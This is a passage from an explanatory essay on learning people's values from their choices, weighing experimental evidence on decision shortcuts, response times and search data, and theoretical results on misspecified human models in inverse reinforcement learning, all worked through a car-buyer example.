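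The study had 673 participants, 184 of them in the main version. They made the same errors with the mirrors, which involved no risk, as with the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97 percent as strong on mirrors as on lotteries, and loss aversion about 80 percent as strong. People who deviated more in the direction of these patterns on lotteries also tended to do so on mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. By Oprea's classification, 82 percent of participants showed the pattern without risk, and only 14 percent showed it for lotteries alone. Oprea reports that the results held with easier arithmetic (90 participants) and with students who had more training and higher pay (113 participants).

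Mohnert and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory predicted choices better than a toolbox of shortcuts did. If Oprea is right, the theory could do so even though its parameters partly measure the use of shortcuts.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. According to Wu's (2025) summary of their argument, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the 75 percent of participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions accounted for most of the similarity between lotteries and mirrors. Among the other 25 percent, the median value for mirrors was correct, while the median for lotteries followed prospect theory. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, adds that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of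 $25, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

Careless answers can imitate the fourfold pattern. Suppose one person in five picks a value at random between $0 and $25 and everybody else values the mirrors correctly. The average values would be

For 10 percent of $25, the calculation is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50. For 90 percent of $25, it is 0.8 × 22.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $20.50.

The first is too high and the second too low. Prospect theory would predict this pattern for lotteries, but nobody in this group distorts probabilities. The median value is still correct in both cases.

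Oprea (2025) argued in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depended on using the median. Among participants who made no errors, the mean values of mirrors still deviated in the direction of prospect theory on every task, and about three quarters of all deviations went that way. He also objected to treating the comprehension questions as a test, since their purpose was to teach. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half over the questions. Only 12 percent of the errors were on the last question and also suggested that participants had confused mirrors with lotteries.

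The reply makes lasting confusion less likely, but it doesn't rule out carelessness. In the example with one careless person in five, the means are wrong on both tasks, and nine out of ten random answers for the first mirror are too high. People who are careless with mirrors are probably careless with lotteries too, which would produce the correlation between the two tasks. Oprea regards low-effort answers as one of the effects of complexity. The disagreement matters little for a learner looking at these participants, because on either account their answers reveal little about their tastes, but it matters a great deal for reinterpreting earlier experiments, where far fewer people gave incoherent answers.

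An experiment with a simpler format supports the critics. According to Data Colada, Wu asked people to choose between a sure amount and either a lottery or its mirror. Random answers here push the results towards an even split, not towards the pattern prospect theory predicts. People chose real lotteries over the sure amount more often when gains were unlikely than when they were likely, but they didn't do this with mirrors.

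Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but disputes what follows from it. He points out that Kahneman and Tversky derived prospect theory (1979) partly from general principles of perception and thought some of its consequences were normatively unacceptable. Finding the pattern without risk therefore supports their explanation. Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea reserves it for rankings that matter to a person's welfare, while Wakker notes that economists commonly apply it to whatever people choose.

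Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested the method itself in a much larger study, *When Are Decisions Improvable*, with several experiments and more than 4,000 participants. In the simplest risky tasks, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. In the riskless versions, both amounts were certain, but people had to calculate one of them. The researchers balanced the amounts so that someone who always took the higher average payoff would choose the "safe" option half the time.

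| Condition | Safe choices, risky tasks | "Safe" choices, riskless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People described the options after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| People described the options before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Format based on Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| The same format, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Either version of that format, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

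The better people understood the riskless tasks, the less risk-averse they appeared in them, but their risk aversion in the risky tasks stayed just as strong. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the match came mainly from people mistaking riskless tasks for risky ones. They also found limited support for the idea that some people avoid the arithmetic by falling back on their attitude to risk. Those people would be using their preference as a shortcut, which reverses the usual interpretation of a match. These results don't prove that the risky choices were good, and the researchers say explicitly that confusion about the riskless tasks is not evidence either way.

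A similar test would have the car buyer choose for a client who has specified weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and will pay them according to the weighted total. Taking car A would be a mistake, and a buyer who takes it anyway is probably using a shortcut, which they may also have used when choosing for themselves. But a buyer with a strict priority for safety might also take A for the client, because they misunderstand the job or find their own priority easier to apply than the client's weights. The result is easier to interpret if the buyer takes B for the client and A for themselves, with the same effort and comparable stakes. They can evidently do the arithmetic, and they are more likely to care about safety as much as their choice suggests.

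Asking the buyer how sure they are would be easier, but the answer doesn't always measure the relevant uncertainty. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, define that uncertainty as doubt about which decision is best given one's own preferences. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because the options seemed about equally good. Even with wording that Enke and his coauthors had developed to measure this doubt, people's main explanations for low confidence suggested that they saw room for a better decision in only 38 percent of the risky choices studied.

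### Asking again

Repeating a choice takes no new equipment and shows how often the buyer contradicts themselves. The chance that they take the same car five times in a row is about 27 percent at k = 1, 53 percent at k = 3, and 6 percent at the switching point.

Knowing which pairs of cars produce contradictions is more useful than knowing how many contradictions there are. Someone who weighs everything but sometimes slips should contradict themselves most often between cars of nearly equal value, and rarely between A and B. Someone who alternates between LEX and WADD will contradict themselves whenever the two strategies pick different cars, however large the difference in value. So if someone often reverses their choice between A and B, but never does so when the safer car is better on everything, that suggests a shortcut.

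People also become more consistent with practice. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024), 308 people in Britain and Germany chose from each of 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. The menus contained two to four lotteries, and participants could pay a small expected cost to avoid choosing. In the last round, 57.5 percent of participants made choices that fitted a single ranking of the lotteries, and 40 percent fitted expected utility theory, nearly twice the shares in the first round. Decisions became significantly faster.

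About a quarter of participants made choices that fit a single ranking in all 75 decisions, and about a fifth made choices that fit expected utility theory throughout. Nearly half of these consistent participants were indifferent between at least two lotteries, which explains some of the apparent contradictions. Those who became consistent during the experiment scored higher on cognitive tests than those who never did. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that if people learn in this way, researchers could justifiably focus on their later choices.

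That is good advice for reducing noise, but consistency doesn't show that people have stopped using shortcuts. LEX produces a perfectly consistent ranking of cars. Choices made with a shortcut can even fit expected utility theory, since a person who always took the lottery with the best chance of the largest prize would look like someone who cares almost exclusively about that prize. Participants who became faster and more consistent may have worked out what they wanted, or they may have settled on an easy rule. To tell the difference, a learner would have to check whether the choices that became consistent also moved towards the option that the same people take when effort is low.

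Repetition also changes how much effort each choice takes. A buyer who knows they will face the same two cars five times can do the sums once and remember the answer. WADD then gains 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 on average for a one-time extra effort of 1.4, and the selection rule gives a 99 percent probability of using it. A buyer who doesn't expect the repetition may instead remember that they took A last time and take it again. In both cases the five choices are not independent, and a learner that multiplies their probabilities will be too confident.

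### Timing the choice

A computer can record response times at almost no cost, but they are hard to interpret. Many researchers interpret them with accumulator models, which have an evidence threshold like the one Lee and Cummins proposed. Ho and Griffiths note that some results from neuroscience support this idea, although researchers still disagree about the mechanism. In the drift-diffusion model, a running total moves towards one option or the other at an average speed v, which grows with the difference in value, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses when the total reaches a distance a in either direction. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the average time is

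average time = (a/v) × tanh(av).

With a = 2, a choice takes 1.9 seconds on average when v = 1 and 3.9 seconds when v = 0.1. A slow choice therefore signals that the two options are close in value.

The car buyer's response time depends on their strategy. They take car A after 3 seconds with LEX or car B after 17 seconds with WADD. A learner that used the drift-diffusion model would interpret the quick choice as a strong preference for A and the slow one as near-indifference. Since A and B are equally good at a weight of 7/8 on safety, the learner would estimate a weight well above 7/8 from the quick choice and close to 7/8 from the slow one. The true weight is 0.5, and the buyer had thought the slow choice through.

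This problem affects even a method designed to need very few assumptions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, showed how response times can reveal preferences when choices are noisy. Choosing x more often than y doesn't prove that a person prefers x, because the noise could be lopsided. Their solution assumes that the noise in the difference in value averages zero and that people choose faster when the difference they feel at that moment is larger. The person then prefers x to y, or is at least indifferent, if

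P(chose x within t seconds) ≥ P(chose y within t seconds) for every t.

The condition means that feelings of any given strength favour x at least as often as they favour y, so the average feeling can't favour y.

At k = 1, the car buyer has chosen A 77 percent of the time after 3 seconds and has not yet chosen B. After 17 seconds, they have chosen A 77 percent of the time and B 23 percent. The condition holds for A, so the learner wrongly concludes that the buyer prefers A. At k = 3, the buyer has chosen A 12 percent of the time after 3 seconds and has not yet chosen B, but after 17 seconds they have chosen B 88 percent of the time and A 12 percent. The lead changes from A to B, so the condition holds for neither car. The theorem is correct, but the buyer violates its assumption about speed by choosing A quickly without comparing the cars' total value.

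People make similar inferences about each other. Gates, Callaway, Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times*, modelled an observer who uses Bayes' rule to invert the drift-diffusion model. As the model predicted, participants thought a person liked the chosen item more when that person had decided quickly. They could also use earlier choices and response times to predict what the person would choose from a new pair. When participants knew whether the person was being cautious or careless, they took that into account. The car learner needs to make the same kind of correction, but it isn't told when the buyer is being careless.

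Engineers have begun to use response times in software that learns preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, combined choices and times with a simplified drift-diffusion model. If a person nearly always picks the same option, their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it, but their speed can supply the missing information. Simulations based on three real data sets showed that the combination learned preferences faster than choices alone. The estimate rests on a simple ratio:

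(share choosing x − share choosing y) / average time = v/a.

For cars A and B, this gives 0.54/6.2 = 0.086 in favour of A at k = 1 and 0.76/15.3 = 0.050 in favour of B at k = 3. A learner would conclude that the buyer's preference had reversed and grown weaker, when only the buyer's strategy had changed.

To find out why a choice is slow, the learner can separately vary how close the options are in total value and how many attributes they have. If the buyer slows down as the cars get closer in value, with the number of attributes fixed, they are probably accumulating evidence. They are probably using a strategy like WADD if adding attributes slows them down even though the difference in value stays the same. Raising the stakes can't distinguish these explanations, because it should slow people down under both.

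Once the learner has good reason to believe in separate strategies, it can add time to the joint model:

P(choice, time | w, λ, β) = Σ P(strategy s | w, λ, β) × P(choice | s, w) × P(time | s).

Slow choices are then the most informative about the weights. A buyer who takes 17 seconds and still chooses car A has probably weighed everything and found A better, so their weight on safety is above 7/8. A buyer who chooses A in 3 seconds reveals only that safety comes first.

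Real response times overlap much more than this. Bettman and colleagues' averages were 12.5 seconds for LEX and 24.6 for WADD. If individual times had a standard deviation of 6 seconds around each average, a learner that put the cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify about one choice in six. Some choices would also be slow because people were interrupted.

### Watching what people look at

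A record of what the buyer looks at gives more direct evidence of the strategy. Experimenters collect it with an eye tracker or Mouselab, a program with covered cells like those in Bettman and colleagues' experiment. For two cars, LEX requires looking at only the two safety scores, while WADD requires looking at all six scores.

The order of search is less reliable. Researchers often calculate an index from the moves between one piece of information and the next:

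(moves within an option − moves within an attribute) / (sum of both).

Someone who uses LEX makes one move, between the two safety scores, and gets −1. Someone who reads all about car A and then all about car B gets +1. But someone who does WADD by comparing the cars on safety, then comfort, then price also gets −1. Counting the cells people open avoids mistaking this person for a LEX user.

Search data change how much the learner can conclude from a choice of car A. If the buyer opened all six cells, they chose A despite its low comfort and price scores, which suggests a weight on safety above 7/8. If they opened only the safety scores, the learner can't infer from the choice how much comfort and price matter to them. They may have taken a shortcut, or they may give safety strict priority. The learner still needs higher stakes or lower effort to distinguish these explanations, but it can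 now watch whether the buyer starts opening the other cells, even on pairs where the extra information doesn't change their choice.

All of this assumes that people use what they look at and don't use what they leave covered. But a buyer who already knows both prices can use them without opening those cells, and a curious buyer may open the cells and then ignore what they find.

The learner can calculate how likely each strategy is to produce the whole sequence of clicks, instead of relying on an index. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies and how they change over time* (Jain et al., 2023) does this for a planning game in which people click on locations to see their rewards before choosing a route. The method compares many strategies and assumes that people tend to keep the same one between rounds, so it can follow a person who gradually learns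 to plan better. An average over all rounds would mix that person's earlier and later strategies together.

For the car buyer, suppose that someone who uses LEX opens just the two safety cells 95 percent of the time, and someone who uses WADD stops there by mistake 5 percent of the time. At k = 1, the learner starts with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. After seeing only the safety cells opened, its probability that the buyer used LEX is

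0.77 × 0.95 / (0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.05) = 0.98.

As with choices, this works only if the person's strategy is on the list.

Recording people's information search can change how they search. Lohse and Johnson (1996), in *A Comparison of Two Process Tracing Methods for Choice Tasks*, had people choose among apartments and gambles while either Mouselab or an eye tracker recorded their search. With Mouselab, people needed more time to get information and searched more systematically. This supports Glöckner and Betsch's complaint about covered cells.

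In the car example, the effect could be large. If moving the mouse adds one second to each reading, WADD's four extra readings increase its extra time from 14 to 18 seconds. The buyer then uses WADD 12 percent of the time at k = 1 instead of 23 percent, and switches at k = 2.25 instead of 1.75. A learner that still assumed 14 seconds would estimate λ at 0.13. The learner can correct for this by measuring how long each cell takes to open and adding that to the time each strategy takes. The corrected model describes a buyer using Mouselab, so the learner has to subtract the mouse time again to predict what the same person would do with an ordinary brochure.

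## Testing the fitted model and what happens when it is wrong

The learner has to test the fitted model before relying on it, and the cheapest test needs no real buyers.

### Fitting simulated buyers

The learner simulates buyers whose weights and thinking costs it has set, gives them the choices that real buyers will face, and fits the model to what they do. The estimates should be close to the values it set. Researchers call this test parameter recovery.

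If the estimates scatter widely around the true values, the learner needs more choices. When λ is 0.1, five choices between cars A and B at k = 1 give a standard error of about 0.04, even if every other parameter is already known. More choices of the same kind won't help if the estimates fall along a curve. For example, at k = 1 with β fixed at 2, a safety weight of 0.5 with λ = 0.1 fits exactly as well as a weight of 0.75 with λ = 0.057. Plotting the estimated weights against the estimates of λ reveals this problem before anyone collects real data. The learner's 90 percent intervals should also contain the true value for about 90 percent of the simulated buyers.

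Passing this test shows that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes. In Zhu and colleagues' study of forgetful users, for example, the learner was given the workings of the maze and the form of the forgetting, and had to estimate only its rate. A harder test is to simulate buyers with one model and fit a different one. If fitting the shortcut model to simulated buyers who have a strict priority yields moderate weights with a narrow range, we should expect the same mistake with real buyers.

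### Predicting choices at other stakes and effort levels

The learner should next compare the fit with simpler explanations. Suppose it has seen many choices between cars A and B, all at k = 1, and the buyer took A in 77 percent of them. The table shows four models that fit these choices equally well, and how often each predicts the buyer will take A in two conditions that the learner hasn't used for fitting.

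| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 1, WADD as fast as LEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcuts, safety weight 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 77% | 12% | 17% |
| Shortcuts, safety weight 0.75, λ = 0.057 | 77% | 60% | 40% |
| Noisy optimality, safety weight 0.95 | 77% | 97% | 77% |
| Strict priority, errors in 23% of choices | 77% | 77% | 77% |

Models are usually tested by predicting data set aside at random. Here those would be choices at k = 1, and all four models would get the same score. **A model can predict choices well and still misjudge how much values and costs each contribute to them**, because prediction tests only their combined effect. Changing the stakes or the effort separates the models because it changes the benefit or cost of thinking without changing the weights.

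A rival model may also fail when the learner fits it to several conditions at once. If the true buyer is the one in the first row and the learner fits noisy optimality to equal numbers of choices at k = 1 and k = 3, the best fit predicts car A 41 percent of the time at k = 1 and 24 percent at k = 3, while the true rates are 77 and 12 percent. The model predicts too few A choices at k = 1 and too many at k = 3, so a learner that checked only the total number of A choices could miss the problem.

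The held-out choices should include different cars as well as new stakes and effort levels, because two buyers with different weights can make the same choices between A and B at every level of stakes and effort.

Economists have a similar reason for modelling preferences. Rawat and Rust explain that a model which only summarises past behaviour can predict the effect of a policy change if the policy has varied enough in the past. Models of preferences are supposed to predict the effects of changes with no close precedent. Nobody can check such a prediction in advance, but there is some reason to trust it if the learner has correctly predicted the effects of smaller changes.

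### Changing the strategy list and the cost

The learner should also refit the model with a different list of strategies or a different cost and check whether the weights change. Suppose it has inferred a weight of 0.5 from choices at k = 10 and has seen the buyer switch strategies at k = 1.75. If WADD takes 14 seconds longer than LEX, λ is 0.1. With Bettman and colleagues' estimated operation times, WADD takes 21.5 seconds longer and λ falls to 0.065. The weight stays at 0.5 in both cases, which is the desired result.

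The weight is much less reliable if the learner has only choices at k = 1 and assumes λ is 0.1. It then infers a weight of 0.5 with the 14-second figure and 0.58 with the 12.1-second average that Bettman and colleagues observed. With 21.5 seconds, no weight fits if safety is the most important attribute.

A missing strategy can distort the inferred preferences more, even when the fit looks excellent. Suppose that at high stakes the buyer adds up the scores without weighting them. This produces the same choices as WADD with weights of one third each, so a learner with only WADD and LEX on its list will infer a safety weight of 1/3 instead of 0.5. When the equal-weights strategy is added to the list, the learner's estimate should spread over most of the possible range, because someone who ignores their weights reveals almost nothing about them. If the estimate widens this much, the earlier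 one was precise only because of which strategies were on the list.

The wrong form of cost is easier to catch, as long as the learner varies effort as well as stakes. Imagine a buyer who loses 1.0 units by starting on the sums and about 0.03 for each further second. WADD's extra cost is still 1.4, so a model with λ = 0.1 predicts this buyer's choices perfectly at every level of stakes. But if a simpler display cuts the extra time to 5 seconds, the model predicts that the buyer will use WADD 65 percent of the time at k = 1, but the buyer uses it 33 percent of the time.

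### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this danger in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99 percent. A learner that selects models by accuracy would then choose the one with the wrong values.

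The same thing could happen with a buyer who makes 99 weekend rentals at k = 1 and one purchase at k = 10. The shortcut model and the strict-priority model both predict that car A is the more likely choice for every rental, so their scores can differ by at most one correct prediction in a hundred. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the person's values. For the buyer, this means scoring the models separately at each level of stakes.

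A model that is right about the underlying mechanism won't necessarily predict better than one that is wrong about it. Steinhardt and Evans give an example from language modelling, where models that treated text as little more than a chain of words predicted the next word better than models that included grammatical structure. This is their reply to an objection they call reasonable, that the correct model should eventually predict better because it should also capture finer details, such as how the person goes about the boring task.

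They also simulated a case in which a learner with the wrong model becomes overconfident. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, which takes 1 unit of effort and earns a reward of unknown size. She puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise, and after six days it is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, this learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate. A second learner allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

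In this example the learner is wrong about how Alice plans, but a learner can also be wrong about what a person knows or which options they have. If someone had already sold car B, the learner could infer nothing from the buyer's choice of A about how much the buyer values comfort or price. Economists usually model unpredictable choices as responses to facts that the chooser can see and the analyst can't. On that reading, the 23 percent of choices in which the buyer took B could come from test drives that the learner didn't know about, without any change of strategy.

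The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that more data would not solve the basic problem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, finding a reasonable account of what the person wants would be an open problem. The learner could use the table to predict anything the person would do, but with prediction alone it could at best imitate the person. To do better than the person, it needs a model of which actions are mistakes, so Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

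A complete table for the car buyer would already include their choices at k = 10 and with an easier display. A recommender that copied the table would still suggest car A for a weekend rental. It could suggest B only if it assumed that the buyer's more careful choices better reflected their values. Christiano doubts error models in general, because he expects that describing how people depart from rationality will be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour. But he thinks simple error models can work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational. Choosing between two cars with three scores each is a very narrow domain, so a method's success there would be little evidence that it would work for planning a city.

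### How much a small error matters

Every model of a person is slightly wrong, so the learner needs to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it can. For any model, any data and any task with continuous actions, such as steering, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose values are so far from the learner's estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. A driver might be especially likely to turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees but not by 12.2 or 12.4, which is unlikely in a real person.

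Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result, which holds if the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the person's values, always curves downwards by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the person's, and is zero when they match exactly. So improving the model lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred values.

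The car buyer's model does not meet this condition. At k = 1, the probability of taking car A jumps from 0.94 to 1 as the weight on safety passes 7/8, because WADD then picks A as well. A curve that always bends downwards can't jump like this. Adding noise to WADD would smooth out the jump, but a mixture of strategies could still violate the condition. The bound is also of little use when the model is badly wrong. Noisy optimality with the true weights and α = 1 predicts that the buyer takes car A 4.7 percent of the time, but the buyer actually takes it 77 percent of the time, which is a divergence of 1.8.

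Hong and colleagues found that better models of people led to better estimates of their preferences. They simulated people who were short-sighted or misjudged how the world works, first in small grid mazes and then in a game of landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, trained a program to imitate them, and gave the learner models that were progressively closer to this program. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position, the only unknown, steadily improved. This is good evidence that the disastrous cases are uncommon, but one position is much easier to infer than several weights and a thinking cost that can offset one another.

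Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates none. A learner that assumes the softmax rule still finds the best course of action if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. The usual buyer satisfies this condition at k = 3, where they take the better car 88 percent of the time, but not at k = 1. The softmax learner is sure to rank all courses of action correctly only if its assumptions are right about everything except the noise level.

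In the car model, assuming the wrong noise level distorts the inferred safety weight. If the learner sees only choices between A and B and fixes β at 8 instead of 2, it infers a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. In an ordinary softmax model, a wrong noise level only rescales the values, but here it also changes how much the buyer seems to gain from thinking, which the learner uses to infer the weight.

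Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the size of the errors. Their distance between two sets of values runs from 0, when both rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. They prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with values, even a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a distance close to 1, because someone with a tiny preference for A behaves almost exactly like someone with a tiny preference for B. Under a softmax rule with α = 1, changing a 0.001 advantage for A to a 0.001 advantage for B lowers the probability of choosing A by only 0.0005.

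In this case, a person with a minute preference loses very little from bad advice. Two of their other results are more troubling. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what actions lead to, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two sets of values are nearly unrelated.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the plain distance between sets of values, which can be tiny for two people with opposite preferences, and for assuming that only one set of values fits the data best. Both are fair criticisms of Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem. But Skalse and Abate's own theorems concern the worst case, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible values may remove it, as long as the true values remain in the set. The car model is restricted in this way, because it allows only weights on three attributes, and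 a single purchase involves no discounting. The refits above show that it is still sensitive to errors in the thinking cost.

### Shortcuts as a source of information

A learner with the right model can benefit from people's limitations. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and gave the learner the correct model of each. In 20 small random environments, all but one type of bias they tried, at some strength, revealed more about the person's values than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of values, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their values, so the learner found out almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed about half of what there was to know about their values.

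The car buyer's shortcuts help in the same way, because a buyer using WADD makes the same choice between A and B whether the safety weight is 0.5 or 0.75. If the learner knows λ and β and thinks the two weights are equally likely, it needs 1 bit of information to tell them apart, and one choice at k = 3 by a buyer who takes shortcuts provides 0.41 bits.

With the wrong model, however, the same behaviour is misleading. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner that assumed noisy optimality often did worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. A learner with the right type of bias usually did better than one that assumed noisy optimality, even if the strength of the bias was wrong. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was also better than ignoring short-sightedness. These simulations don't show how often a researcher would identify the right type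 of bias in real people.

The car example suggests that the direction of the error matters too. Given enough choices between A and B at k = 3, a learner that assumes half the true λ still infers the right weight for both buyers. One that assumes double the true λ infers a weight of 0.5 for the buyer whose weight is 0.75, because it attributes that buyer's frequent choices of car A to the cost of thinking.

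Learning the bias from data would avoid having to guess its type. Rohin Shah and others tried this in 2019, using people's behaviour on several similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group found it difficult without prior knowledge of the bias. Chan and colleagues report that the benefit over assuming noisy optimality was very limited, which Shah and his coauthors attributed to the neural network they used to imitate planning. If that is the reason, better networks could help, but researchers would still need to assume something about how people plan, because otherwise any behaviour fits any values.

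More recent studies have not changed this much. Zhu and colleagues (2025) assumed the form of the bias instead of learning it. Abels and colleagues (2026) made predictions from one game to another, which is closer to the kind of test the car learner needs, but they did not vary the cost of thinking separately from the payoffs.

### A detailed model or a vague one

In practice, the learner has to choose between a detailed model that may be wrong and a vague one that reveals less. Suppose again that it is given β = 2 and only choices at k = 1, 77 percent of which are for car A. If it fixes λ at 0.1, it infers a weight on safety of exactly 0.5. If it leaves λ open, it can only narrow the weight to between 1/3 and 7/8 and λ to between 0.04 and 0.13. If the buyer's λ is really 0.057, their weight is 0.75 and the exact estimate is wrong, but the ranges contain the true values whether λ is 0.057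 or 0.1.

The vague model is good enough for advice about cars A and B, because B is better whenever the weight on safety is below 7/8. It is too vague for a pair where the safer car leads by one point on safety and trails by two on both other attributes, because the safer car is then better only if the weight is above 2/3. Advice based on the detailed model would be to buy the less safe car, which is wrong for the buyer whose weight is 0.75.

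Chan and colleagues' results favour the detailed model, since even a rough model of the right bias did better than one that assumed noisy optimality. A detailed model also makes definite predictions about new stakes and effort levels, so the learner can find out if it is wrong. A vague model is harder to refute, but it is less likely to exclude the buyer's true weights. This matters because Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a small error can badly mislead a learner that trusts its model completely.

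A sensible compromise is to start with the vague model and add only details that have passed a test on held-out conditions. If the learner has seen this buyer switch at the predicted stakes and respond as predicted to an easier display, it can use a specific λ. If its λ comes from other people or a different task, it should keep the range wide and give advice only when every value in the range leads to the same advice.

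## Deciding which part of the fit counts as the person's values

Suppose the fitted model has passed every test, and the car buyer really does have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a thinking cost of 0.1 per second. An adviser who wants to recommend a car still has to decide what to do with these numbers. The natural answer is to treat the weights as the buyer's values and ignore the thinking cost, which means recommending car B even for the weekend rentals where the buyer usually takes A. This answer relies on three premises:

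- The weights are stable, so they stay the same when the buyer faces a different situation or a different kind of question.
- The buyer would endorse the weights on reflection.
- Thinking costs are only obstacles that keep the buyer from getting what they want.

A good fit is only partial evidence of stability, because all of the learner's data are choices between cars. A good fit can't establish the other two premises, which are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

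### Stable weights or preferences built on the spot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave the classic evidence against stability in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of gambles, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 33 percent chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If these people had fixed weights for the size of a prize and the chance of winning it, their choices and prices should have ranked the gambles the same way.

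A later study, *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988), is even closer to the car example. Participants considered two road-safety programmes, one of which prevented more casualties but cost much more. About two thirds of those asked to choose picked the safer programme. When others had to fill in a missing cost to make the two programmes equally good, hardly any gave a figure that implied the same preference. People gave safety much more weight when choosing than when filling in the cost.

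Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argue in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* that people often don't have a ready-made preference to report, so they build one when asked. They propose a "building code" for researchers, a set of good practices that make people consider their objectives and face the trade-offs before they state a value. On this view, the buyer worked out the weight of 0.5 on safety at high stakes, and if a different but equally careful procedure would have led them to 0.7, there is no fact about which weight is the real one.

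Under the joint model, the road-safety result has a less drastic explanation. People may have used LEX when choosing, while filling in a cost forced them to weigh safety against money, so their weights could have been the same in both tasks. An adviser can check this with the car buyer by asking how much comfort would make up for a point of safety and comparing the answer with the weights inferred at k = 10. If they differ even when the buyer has plenty of time and help with the arithmetic, strategy switching isn't the explanation.

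There is also evidence that parts of people's preferences are stable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, cite research on "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary starting number swayed what people would pay, but they still responded sensibly to changes in price, quantity and quality. This kind of instability would matter little for the car learner, because it can recover only ratios. The paper also cites a study of employees' insurance choices, in which people who took more risk on one type of cover tended to do so on others, but the link with how they invested their retirement savings was weaker.

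In their own study, Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in one setting also do so in another. They matched two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket shoppers with 22 investment decisions that the same people made in an experiment. In each setting, they measured how far each person's choices departed from maximising a single utility function. The two scores were uncorrelated. Among 302 other shoppers who did three experimental tasks, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Correlations within the supermarket data, both between types of food and between years, were mostly below 0.2.

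This is evidence against treating consistency as a general trait, but it is only weak evidence about weights. Two people can be equally consistent and want different things, and one person can have the same tastes in two places but choose more carelessly in one. In the supermarket, Chen and colleagues could distinguish only 23 percent of the shoppers from people choosing at random, compared with 77 percent in the experiment. With so much noise, a strong correlation was unlikely.

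The adviser only needs the buyer to weigh safety, comfort and price the same way across different cars, stakes and displays, not in every part of life. The learner can test this, and it seems plausible for cars. It is less plausible for unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment, where people may have no settled weights to find.

### Would the buyer endorse the weights?

People can also have stable weights they would rather not have. A buyer who grew up poor might always give price more weight than they think they should.

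In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) developed a way to test whether people stand by their choices. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included six axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, which requires someone who chooses X over Y and Y over Z to choose X over Z. If a participant accepted a rule, the experimenters could use it to make a choice for them with real money. Participants accepted the axioms about 85 percent of the time and reversed versions, such as choosing Z over X in the same situation, only about 10 percent of the time.

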